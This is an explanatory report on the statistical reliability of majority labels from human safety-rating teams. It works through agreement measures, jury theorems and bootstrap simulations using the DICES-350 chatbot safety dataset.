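# Reliability of majority votes by AI safety rating teams

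## Safety ratings, majority labels and the DICES data

Companies that build chatbots, and the outside groups that test them, need to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Few kinds of harm can be checked automatically, so people read the answers and judge them. Each judgment is a safety rating. Raters often disagree about the same answer, and evaluators usually take the label that most of them chose. They then use this majority label to train the next model or as the standard in an evaluation. The label's reliability depends on whether a different group of raters would have reached the same majority on the same answer.

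In this report, an item is one AI output, usually the last reply in a conversation. The pool is everyone whose ratings are in a dataset, and a team is a small group of raters whose votes are combined. The pool majority is the label that most of the pool chose for an item.

### From votes to one label

In a typical task, the rater reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot and answers questions about the final reply, which is highlighted. A written safety policy defines what counts as harmful. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the data described below.

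A majority always exists when an odd number of raters choose between two labels. An even team can tie, so the evaluator needs a rule, such as counting ties as unsafe. If raters can also answer "unsure", a team of three can split three ways. When there are more than two options, researchers often take the plurality, the most common answer, even if it falls short of half. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) applied this rule to crowd ratings of images on a severity scale and found the same trends with the median and the mean. Checks like this offer less reassurance on a safe/unsafe question, because one changed vote can flip the label.

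Combining votes also loses information, because a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote for "unsafe" produce the same label. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a study with American and Indian raters, concluded that even unanimous labels may be unreliable for a significant part of the data when few people rate each item.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort the causes of disagreement among raters into three kinds: raters misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or raters hold different values. They looked for examples in the DICES ratings. For each rater, they fitted a small set of explicit rules that predicts the rater's labels from features of the conversation. They then compared those rules with a set fitted to gold labels from safety experts.

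Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot replied harmlessly. Their instructions were to judge only the reply, so this looks like a misreading. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called those replies safe, but the policy did not settle whether deflection is good enough, and the raters' view is reasonable. Some raters also saw follow-up questions about a harmful topic as an invitation to continue.

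Differences in values are harder to identify. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values to follow. Their method also infers motives from labels alone, but a rater who marks down the whole conversation may have misread the instructions or disagreed with them.

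Raters are not perfectly consistent with themselves either. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* checks 19 people who took part in both of its phases and describes their consistency as inadequate.

Adding raters to a team tends to cancel out careless slips, but not a misreading that half the raters share. A real split in values leaves the vote nearly even however many people take part.

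### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, which is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, averaged over all pairs of raters. The table below is a made-up example with three raters and six conversations.

| Conversation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
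| 3 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

A and B give the same label on three of the six conversations, A and C on four, and B and C on five. Average pairwise agreement is therefore 12 out of 18, or 67%. Voting also reduces the share of "unsafe" labels in the table, from a third of the individual ratings to one in six of the majority labels.

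Raw agreement makes raters look more reliable than they are when one label is common. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates this with two people who never look at the item. Each rolls a die and answers "yes" on a six and "no" otherwise, and they agree 72% of the time.

Chance-corrected measures subtract this effect. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

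kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two people would reach by labeling at random, each with their own label frequencies. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, A says "unsafe" half the time and B a third of the time. The expected agreement is ½ × ⅓ for "unsafe" plus ½ × ⅔ for "safe", which makes 50%. They actually agree on 50%, so their kappa is zero. For B and C the observed figure is 83% and the expected figure 61%, which gives a kappa of 0.57.

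With many raters, a single summary is more useful than a separate figure for each pair. Fleiss's kappa puts the average pairwise agreement, here 67%, into the same formula and calculates expected agreement from the label frequencies of the whole table. Expected agreement is (⅓)² + (⅔)², or 56%, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.25.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is 6 pairs out of 18, or 0.333. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the table without replacement differ, which is 2 × 6 × 12 / (18 × 17) = 0.471. Alpha is therefore 0.29. The gap between 0.25 and 0.29 comes from the small size of the table and disappears in large datasets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends alpha for messy data because it can be calculated with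 any number of raters and with missing ratings.

The intraclass correlation measures much the same quantity in a different way. It is the share of the variation in the labels, coded 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, that comes from differences between conversations rather than differences between raters looking at the same conversation. The calculation takes three steps.

1. Variation between conversations. The six averages are 1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 and 0, around an overall average of ⅓. Their squared distances from it add up to ⅔. Multiplying by three raters and dividing by five (one less than the number of conversations) gives 0.40.
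2. Variation within conversations. The squared distances of the labels from their own conversation's average add up to 2. Dividing by 12 (18 labels minus six averages) gives 0.167.
3. The single-rater intraclass correlation is (0.40 − 0.167) / (0.40 + 2 × 0.167) = 0.32. The version for the average of all three raters is (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.40 = 0.58.

The single-rater figure measures how reliably one person's label reflects the conversation rather than the rater. The averaged figure measures the same thing for the mean of several people's labels, and it is always higher when there is any agreement at all. If the single-rater figure is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the figure for an average of K raters as K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r). Papers sometimes report only the averaged figure, which can make raters who often disagree appear to agree, so readers may want to check which figure is reported.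 The averaged figure also refers to the share of raters who said "unsafe". A majority vote turns that share into a label using a threshold of one half, and its repeatability depends on how many items have shares near that threshold.

For that reason, none of these measures directly shows how reliable majority votes are. Consensus reliability does, by measuring how often a team's majority vote matches a reference vote. The result depends a good deal on the choice of reference. In the table, single raters match the majority vote in 15 of 18 cases (83%) but match one another only 67% of the time. Part of the difference arises because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

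### Repeatable is not the same as right

A measurement is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives the same answer, and valid if that answer is correct by some outside standard. A bathroom scale that shows five pounds too much every morning is reliable but not valid. Averaging ten readings helps if the scale's readings vary from one weighing to the next, but it doesn't correct a consistent error.

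Safety ratings can go wrong in the same way if most people in a pool misread the task and judge the user's behavior instead of the chatbot's reply. Large teams drawn from that pool would repeatedly return the same wrong majority label. Adding raters would not correct this, because it reduces only random error. Stanford AIMS Lab makes this point about AI judges that share a bias, and it applies equally to people.

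Reliability limits how valid a label can be, because a label that changes with every new team cannot be a good guide to anything, but a reliable label can still be invalid. Checking validity requires an outside standard, usually expert judgment, and experts also disagree with one another. In the DICES data, the gold labels differ from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations.

### The DICES-350 dataset

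Most of the later simulations draw on DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset that a team led by Google Research released in 2023. It has two parts, and the smaller one, DICES-350, is the important one here.

The dataset contains 350 conversations of at most five turns. They come from about 8,000 conversations that Google had collected for its LaMDA language models, in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something undesirable. Aroyo and colleagues picked the 350 so that about half already carried an "unsafe" label from an earlier round of rating. About 22% touch on race and 14% on politics. Experts rated somewhat more than 40% as benign and the rest as debatable, moderate or extreme, in roughly equal parts.

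The DICES conversations are hard to rate. Ordinary chatbot traffic presumably contains far more replies that nobody objects to, and a second team would usually reach the same majority vote on those. The chatbot is also several generations old. Oesterling and colleagues describe its replies as often friendly and non-committal, expressing confusion or asking a clarifying question where a refusal might be expected. Raters can easily disagree about whether such replies are safe.

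The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged all 350 conversations. The team then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

| | Recruited | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 57 |
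| Men | 61 | 47 |
| Gen Z | 56 | 49 |
| Millennial | 36 | 28 |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 27 |
| White | 30 | 25 |
| Black | 29 | 23 |
| Latine | 22 | 22 |
| Asian | 26 | 21 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 |
| Total | 123 | 104 |

Of the 19 raters removed, 14 were men and none were Latine. Nearly half of the 104 who remain belong to Gen Z, so their majority verdict can't be taken as that of the American public. Agreement also differs between the racial groups, so a team's make-up can matter as well as its size.

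Studies that reuse the data differ on whether to include the 19 raters whom the dataset's makers judged unreliable. *GRASP* (2023), an analysis of disagreement between groups of raters, leaves them out. Oesterling and colleagues use all 123 raters, so some of the misreadings they found may come from those 19.

For each conversation, the raters first said whether they could understand it, then answered 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The field list in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shows what the questions covered.

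| Category | Questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 8 | dangerous content; derogatory content; insensitivity; obscenity; sexually suggestive content; regulated goods; personal information; medical, legal, financial or relationship advice |
| Unfair bias | 4 | bias about inherited attributes; gender or sexual orientation; beliefs; status |
| Misinformation | 1 | false or outdated theories |
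| Political affiliation | 1 | taking sides on, or playing down, a controversial topic |
| Policy violations | 2 | polarizing topics; endorsements of brands, people or products |

Three of the categories also had an "other" option, so a rater had 19 chances to say "yes".

Aroyo and colleagues combined these answers into one overall rating. Any "yes" makes the rating unsafe. If there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the rating is unsure. The rating is safe only if the rater answered "no" to every question.

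Under this rule, two raters can both reach "unsafe" for unrelated reasons, one because of a stereotype and the other because of a brand name. Mistakes also add up across the 19 options. If a rater had a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each one, independently, about 17% of harmless replies would be rated unsafe. Some of the disagreement in the overall ratings may therefore come from the form rather than the raters' opinions. The dataset's creators say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from error and poor task design.

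The 104 remaining raters produced 36,400 overall ratings (104 × 350). Just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Two people labeling at random with those frequencies would agree about 47% of the time.

Real raters do better than that, but not by much. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured Krippendorff's alpha on 300 of the conversations, repeatedly drawing three ratings for each, and got 0.20. If the label frequencies above hold for that subset, two raters agree about 58% of the time. The same procedure gave 0.20 for a dataset on irony, 0.38 for moral judgments of everyday anecdotes, 0.72 for spotting abuse in conversations with AI systems, and 0.88 for sorting small photographs into ten categories. *AltRA-Test* treats 0.20 as the lowest alpha at which ratings carry a shared signal worth relying on, so DICES-350 is right at the threshold.

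The pool as a whole can be reliable even when individual raters agree little. If we take 0.20 as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.43 for the average of three raters and 0.96 for the average of all 104. The share of the pool that calls a reply unsafe should therefore be quite stable, which makes the pool majority a fair reference for judging small teams. The majority is least reliable on conversations where the pool splits almost evenly, because a few different raters could have changed the result.

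### Why a complete table is rare and useful

A fully crossed design, in which every rater judges every item, takes a lot of rater time. Aroyo and colleagues put the median time per conversation at 120 seconds. At that pace, one rater needs nearly 12 hours to judge 350 conversations, and 123 raters need more than 1,400 hours in total. Five raters per conversation would have needed fewer than 60 hours.

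Most projects therefore divide the items among raters. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on training safety classifiers, six university students labeled about 320 prompts each. All six labeled the same items only in a pilot of 30 prompts, and after that each had a separate share. This design yields many labels for the money but almost no data for estimating how a different student would have voted. Crowd workers choose their tasks and may stop after a few, and many published datasets omit who gave which label. Earlier statistical tests require the same people to label all the items, and 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues examined did not meet that requirement. Even in the larger of the two parts of DICES, which has 990 conversations and 173 raters, each person rated only some of the conversations.

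With a complete table, researchers can form teams after the fact. They can pick any three of the 104 raters and compute the majority votes those three would have given on all 350 conversations. There are 182,104 possible teams of three and about 26 trillion teams of ten. Because each simulated team has the same members for every conversation, its votes reflect their lasting habits, such as one rater's strictness or a blind spot that two raters share. With an incomplete table, researchers can still draw three ratings for each conversation, but the ratings come from different people each time, so the simulated votes don't preserve the habits of a particular team.

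Aroyo and colleagues noted that having so many ratings per conversation would let researchers resample the data to model teams of the usual size. They left finding the ideal number of raters per conversation to future work.

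## What probability theory predicts as a team grows

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet asked how often the majority of a jury reaches the correct verdict. His jury theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each juror chooses the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half. It also assumes that jurors are independent, so learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is correct rises as the jury grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches 1.

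The votes behave like tosses of a weighted coin, where heads is a correct vote and has probability p. Over many tosses the share of heads settles near p, so if p is 0.6, a long run is very unlikely to have fewer than half heads. By the same reasoning, if jurors are right less than half the time, their majority becomes more likely to be wrong as their number grows.

### Objections to the theorem

Most criticism concerns the independence assumption. Jurors who never confer still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and explains why they are hard to remove. A theorist can restore independence by looking only at cases where the shared evidence is the same. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and jurors are wrong more often than right, which violates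 the competence assumption.

The entry's preferred version allows for this. It assumes only that circumstances favoring the truth by a given amount are more common than circumstances favoring error by the same amount. Reliability then still rises with jury size, but only toward the share of cases where circumstances favor the truth (plus half of any neutral cases).

The Condorcet jury theorem's assumption about voters' competence is also disputed. Voters don't all have to be equally competent, and *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem that use the group's average competence. But *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold when nothing is known about the voters. Relying on the theorem therefore requires evidence that the voters are good at the task.

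### A version without a correct answer

A more basic problem is that a safety rating may have no correct answer. Jury theorems assume that some fact makes one option correct, however people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether such facts exist for moral judgments is controversial, and that in politics the real problem is often an ambiguous question. A safety policy that does not settle whether a chatbot may change the subject leaves raters with the same problem.

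The theorem survives if "correct" is replaced by "the same as the pool majority". Suppose 60% of the pool calls a reply safe and 40% calls it unsafe. A rater picked at random from the pool then gives the majority label with probability 0.6. This probability is above one half on every item by definition, unless the pool is exactly tied. Random selection also provides the independence. Once the item's split is known, the first rater's vote says almost nothing about the second's, even if the pool contains cliques of people who think alike. (Picking different people from a finite pool creates a slight dependence, which is small for a team of ten from a pool of 104.)

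Both disputed assumptions now hold by construction, but the conclusion is weaker because a growing team's vote converges on the pool majority, whether or not that majority is right. The DICES majority disagrees with the experts' gold labels on 34% of conversations, so as teams drawn from that pool grow, their votes would approach 66% agreement with the experts.

A team's rate of agreement with the experts could even approach the whole pool's 66% from above. If the pool split 90/10 on the conversations where its majority agrees with the experts, and 55/45 on the rest, a single random rater would match the experts 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.45 = 75% of the time. A large enough team would then be more repeatable than a single rater but less valid.

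### The chance of a match on one item

Let p be the share of the pool that chose the majority label on an item, and let n be the size of the team, for now an odd number. The chance that the team's vote matches the pool majority is the binomial sum

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. A team of three matches if all three members give the majority label or exactly two do. For a 60/40 item that is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%.

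| Pool's split | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 60/40 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 97.9% |
| 70/30 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| 80/20 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90/10 | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

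Going from three raters to nine helps most on items split about 70/30, where the team's majority matches the pool majority nearly 12 percentage points more often. On a 90/10 item, three raters already match it 97.2% of the time, so more raters can add little. Items closer to an even split leave more room to improve, but the match rate rises slowly as raters are added.

Adding two raters changes the result only when the existing team is split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. The net gain is the chance that they correct a mismatch minus the chance that they create one, and this difference is small when p is near one half. On a 60/40 item, going from one rater to three adds 4.8 percentage points, and the next three pairs of raters add 3.5, 2.8 and 2.3.

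For larger teams, the normal approximation to the binomial gives a simple rule. The team size needed for a 90% match is roughly

n ≈ 1.64 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

This comes to about 40 raters for a 60/40 item, about 160 for a 55/45 item, and more than 4,000 for a 51/49 item. Halving the pool's margin roughly quadruples the number of raters needed.

The margin of a team's vote also indicates how reliable the vote is. If an evaluator knows that the pool is split 60/40 on an item but not which way, a unanimous vote of three matches the pool majority 77% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 60% of the time. Under the same assumption, a 5–4 vote among nine raters is exactly as reliable as a 2–1 vote among three, because opposing votes cancel out and both margins are one vote.

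Members of larger teams also disagree more often, even when the majority is very reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often at least two members vote on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the advisers split this way about 61% of the time. So a few dissenting votes in a large team are not a sign that the vote has failed.

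### A set of easy and close items

Real sets contain items with many different splits. In a simple example, two thirds of the items are split 90/10 and the remaining third 55/45. The match rate for the set is the weighted average of the rates for the two groups.

| Team size | 90/10 items | 55/45 items | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 62.1% | 87.3% |
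| 25 | over 99.9% | 69.2% | 89.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84.4% | 94.8% |

Tripling the team from three to nine raises the overall rate by only about three points. Slightly more than half of that gain comes from the easy items, which outnumber the 55/45 items two to one. With nine raters, nearly all the remaining mismatches are on the 55/45 items, and adding 16 more raters raises the overall rate by less than two and a half points.

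The vote margin helps identify close items. In this set, a unanimous team of three matches the pool majority 95% of the time, and a team that splits 2–1 matches it 70% of the time. Close items make up only a third of the set but account for about 58% of the 2–1 votes.

Putting the average split into the formula overstates how often a team matches the pool majority. The average majority share here is 78.3%. If every item had that split, nine raters would match the pool majority 97% of the time instead of 87%. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with a larger gap, in which 14 advisers are right 70% of the time on average. The majority is right 94% of the time if the advisers' accuracy is the same on every question, but only 76% of the time if it is 89% on half of the questions and 51% on the others.

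### Agreement between two teams

An evaluator usually wants to know whether a second team would give the same label. Suppose two teams of the same size are drawn separately from the same pool, and each matches the pool majority on an item with probability P. With two labels, the teams agree if both match the pool majority or both miss it, so the chance of agreement is

A = P² + (1 − P)²

On an item that splits raters 60/40, the majority of a three-person team has a 64.8% chance of choosing the more popular answer, so two independent teams agree 54% of the time (0.648² + 0.352²). With teams of nine, agreement rises to 61%. On a 90/10 item, two teams of three agree 95% of the time.

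Whenever P is between one half and one, A is lower than P. The same team's vote therefore looks less reliable when compared with a second team's vote than with the pool majority. This is because the second team's vote has its own sampling error, whereas the pool majority is fixed.

For a whole set, the chance that two teams agree has to be calculated for each item and then averaged. In the mixed set above, two single raters agree on 71.5% of items, two teams of three on 80% and two teams of nine on 84%. Applying the formula directly to the overall match rate of 84% for teams of three would give only 73%. This figure is too low because the teams' mismatches fall on the same close items, so both teams often mismatch on the same item.

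High agreement cannot show that either team is right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, studies how to grade a test without an answer key and uses an identity for two judges on a two-label question:

agreement = 1 − (first judge's error rate) − (second judge's error rate) + 2 × (share of items both get wrong)

Two judges who each err on 10% of items, but never on the same ones, agree 80% of the time. Two who each err on 30% of items and share two thirds of those errors also agree 80% of the time. Without gold labels, an evaluator who sees only the agreement rate can't tell these pairs apart.

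### Why the tenth rater adds nothing

If a coin flip settles ties between two labels, a team of ten matches the pool majority exactly as often as a team of nine. Sasahara and colleagues state this for independent advisers of equal accuracy, and a short proof shows that it holds more widely.

Take a team of ten and compare two ways of reaching a label.

1. Count all ten votes and flip a coin if they tie.
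2. Discard one randomly chosen member's vote and take the majority of the other nine.

If one label leads among the ten votes, it leads by at least two, so discarding one vote at random cannot change the result. If the votes are tied 5–5, the discarded vote is equally likely to come from either side, and the other side then wins 5–4, which is equivalent to breaking the tie with a coin flip. Discarding a random vote therefore produces each label with the same probability as keeping all ten votes and flipping a coin for ties. Removing a random member from a random team of ten leaves a random team of nine, so a team of nine also produces each label with that probability.

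The argument works for any even team size and does not assume that the raters are independent, but it requires exactly two labels. If "unsure" counts as a third, one label can lead by a single vote and lose that lead when a vote is discarded.

Under other tie rules, the result depends on whether most of the pool calls the item safe or unsafe. Suppose ties count as unsafe and a team of four judges an item that 60% of the pool calls safe. The team needs three "safe" votes to match the pool, which happens 47.5% of the time. If 60% of the pool calls the item unsafe, two "unsafe" votes are enough, and the team matches the pool 82.1% of the time. The average of the two is 64.8%, the same as for a team of three. This rule may be sensible if missing a harmful reply is the worse mistake, but any gain in consensus reliability comes from the mix of items rather than from the fourth rater.

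### Reliability of averaged scores

Evaluators can also keep the share of raters who said "unsafe" instead of reducing it to a label. The reliability of that share follows the Spearman–Brown formula, which is easy to derive. Call the variation in labels between items S and the variation between raters on the same item E, so that one rater's reliability is r = S / (S + E). Averaging n raters leaves S as it was and divides E by n, which gives

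R = S / (S + E/n) = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Solving for the team size gives

n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

When r is 0.20, the agreement measured for DICES-350, an average needs 16 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 36 to reach 0.90. When r is 0.40, it needs 6 raters to reach 0.80 and 14 to reach 0.90. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes about 2.25 times as many raters, whatever r is. The same arithmetic applies to the length of a test. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, lengthening a benchmark from 50 to 100 questions raises its reliability from 0.80 to 0.89.

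Medical researchers have long applied this reasoning to diagnoses. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, interpreted kappa as a measure of a diagnosis's reliability and proposed combining several unreliable diagnoses into a better one. But doctors often have to decide whether to treat, and Kraemer (1992), in *How many raters?*, asked whether a consensus diagnosis makes such binary decisions more reliable.

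Adding raters improves a yes-or-no label less than it improves an average. The table shows this for the mixed set, assuming that half the items of each kind lean toward "safe" and half toward "unsafe". It gives the correlation between two separate teams' shares of "unsafe" votes, followed by the correlation between their majority labels.

| Team size | Shares of "unsafe" votes | Majority labels |
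|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The average of nine ratings shows quite well whether an item splits raters 90/10 or 55/45. Taking the majority label means choosing a side even on the 55/45 items, where the choice is nearly arbitrary. An evaluator who uses the Spearman–Brown formula to set the team size and then publishes majority labels will overestimate how repeatable those labels are.

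### Raters who make the same mistakes

So far the team has been a random draw from the pool. A real team may come from one agency, or one person may have trained all its members, so they may share errors that the wider pool does not. The usual way to express the cost is in effective votes, the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the team:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

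Here r is the average correlation between two members' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. It follows from the variance of an average. If each member's error has variance v, the average of n errors has variance v × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r). As the team grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches r × v, which is the variance of an average of 1/r independent errors. No team can therefore be worth more than 1/r votes. If r is 0.2, the limit is five votes. Three raters are then worth 2.1 votes, ten are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8.

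This formula has the same denominator as Spearman–Brown, but here r is the correlation between raters' errors, whereas in Spearman–Brown it is the correlation between their labels. The DICES-350 agreement of 0.20 is a correlation between labels, which arises because some replies really are worse than others and raters notice. That shared perception is the signal in Spearman–Brown. Putting 0.20 into the effective-votes formula would give the absurd result that all 104 raters are worth fewer than five votes, even though their average has a reliability of 0.96.

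Kohli therefore marks each judge's answer right or wrong against the majority of 100 people and correlates the marks. This correlation still partly reflects some items being harder for every judge. In the mixed set, random raters vote independently on every item, but they miss the pool majority more often on the 55/45 items, so their errors have a correlation of 0.16 across the whole set. At that correlation, the formula would cap a team of any size at about six effective votes, although the team's match rate actually climbs toward 100% as it grows. To test how much difficulty matters, Kohli shuffles each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. Most of the correlation disappears, so most of it did not come from difficulty, and Kohli concludes that the nine AI judges are worth only about two votes.

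Another problem with using effective votes to predict majority decisions is that the same judges can have different effective sizes depending on what is being measured, as Li, Yu and Li (2026) show in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* The variance argument above concerns averages, whereas a majority vote depends on the whole pattern of agreement. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that raters with the same pairwise correlation can produce very different majorities.

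The difference can be large in a classic model of dependence, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the model into covariances and correlations. Suppose the pool splits 60/40 on an item, the leader is a random member of the pool, and everyone else on the team copies the leader one time in five. The correlation between two followers is then 0.2², or 0.04. By the formula, a very large team is equivalent to 25 independent raters, who have a match rate of 85% in the first table. But when the leader picks the minority label, only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the followers choose the majority label, so a large team picks the minority label too. Its match rate is therefore 60%, no better than one person's.

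Correlation can also be harmless. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers who are all right 50% of the time, all wrong 20% of the time, and split 2–1 in favor of the right answer the other 30%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between them is about 0.52, so by the formula they are equivalent to roughly one and a half independent votes. Their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for three equally accurate independent advisers.

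When teams are drawn at random, correlation between raters affects how much the teams differ from one another. If the same raters are strict on every item, a team that happens to include several of them will lean toward "unsafe" across the whole set. Correlation does not change the average match rate over all possible teams, because on each item the team is still a random sample of the pool's votes.

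### What has to be measured

The formulas require the pool's split on each item, which neither theory nor the usual agreement statistics can supply. Two DICES-350 raters agree about 58% of the time. If we ignore the "unsure" label, that figure would result if every conversation were split 70/30, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A team of three would then match the pool majority 78% of the time and a team of nine 90% of the time. But the same 58% would result if the pool were unanimous on 16% of conversations and almost evenly divided on the rest, and then both teams would match the pool majority only about 60% of the time. These two cases are the extremes, and the same pairwise agreement is compatible with any result between them.

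Probability theory also does not determine how strongly raters' errors are correlated, or whether the correlation comes from copying, shared training or similar values. Researchers can measure both the splits and the correlations from a complete table of ratings such as DICES-350.

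## How bootstrap simulation builds teams from real ratings

To simulate small teams from a complete table of ratings, a computer picks a few raters at random, works out their majority vote on every item, and repeats this thousands of times with different raters. The method is a version of the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented in the 1970s. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that drawing many samples from the whole population would be ideal but is usually too expensive, so the bootstrap treats the one available sample as an estimate of the population and draws from that instead.

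Bootstrap samples are usually as large as the original sample, but they can be smaller or larger. Drawing three raters from a pool of 104 gives an estimate of what would have happened with a team of three.

### The procedure

1. Arrange the ratings in a table with one row for each item and one column for each rater.
2. Fix the team's size and make-up, for example any three raters, or a quota team with a set number from each demographic group.
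3. Draw the team at random.
4. Calculate the average pairwise agreement among its members.
5. Take the team's majority vote on each item, using a stated rule for ties.
6. Compare these votes with a named reference, such as the pool majority, and record the share that match.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times, then report the mean and spread of the results.

Each repetition is called a replicate. The made-up table below has seven raters and five conversations, with U for "unsafe" and S for "safe".

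| Conversation | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Pool majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | U | U | U | U | S | U (6–1) |
| 2 | U | U | S | U | S | S | U | U (4–3) |
| 3 | U | S | U | S | S | U | S | S (4–3) |
| 4 | S | S | U | S | U | S | S | S (5–2) |
| 5 | S | S | S | S | S | U | S | S (6–1) |

Three replicates with teams of three might come out like this.

| Team | Votes on conversations 1–5 | Pairwise agreement | Match with pool majority |
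|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, F | U, S, U, S, S | 60% | 60% |
| B, D, E | U, U, S, S, S | 73% | 100% |
| C, E, G | U, S, S, U, S | 47% | 60% |

The mean match rate is 73%. Only 35 different teams of three are possible here, so a computer can also evaluate all of them. Their mean match rate is 82%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between teams.

### Why agreement stays flat as teams grow

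The next table covers every possible team of three, five and seven.

| Team size | Average pairwise agreement | Least and most agreeing teams | Average match with pool majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 33% and 87% | 82% |
| 5 | 56% | 48% and 68% | 89% |
| 7 | 56% | only one team | 100% |

Every pair of raters is equally likely to end up on a team together, so the average pairwise agreement over all teams equals the average over all pairs in the pool, whatever the team size. The spread shrinks as teams grow because a larger team contains more pairs (three in a team of three, 45 in a team of ten), so one unusual pair matters less. Large teams drawn from the same pool also share many members, which makes their averages more alike.

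Herrmann, Obaidi and Klünder (2025), in *Modeling Communication Perception in Development Teams Using Monte Carlo Methods*, found this pattern in real ratings. Their data came from a survey in which people with programming experience labeled 100 statements from software projects as positive, neutral or negative, with no guidelines. The researchers kept the 45 people who had labeled every statement and put them in 1,000 random orders. For each order, they calculated Fleiss's kappa for the first two people, then the first three, and so on up to all 45. The median kappa stayed close to the full group's value at every group size, but the spread grew quickly as the groups got smaller.

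Herrmann and colleagues then simulated development teams of seven, whose kappa averaged 0.22. When they left out one member, the kappa of the remaining six typically differed from the full team's by 19%. The difference was 31% with five members, 65% with three, and 119% with two. The last of these corresponds to a kappa range from about −0.04 to 0.48. They conclude that a manager who wants to know a team's mood should survey everyone.

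That advice is about kappa, the agreement statistic. Kappa can change a lot without changing any majority label, so the study does not show how many raters a label needs. The spread also has to reach zero at seven raters, because the subset is then the whole team. Most participants were students with little professional experience, and those who finished all 100 statements may differ from those who stopped early.

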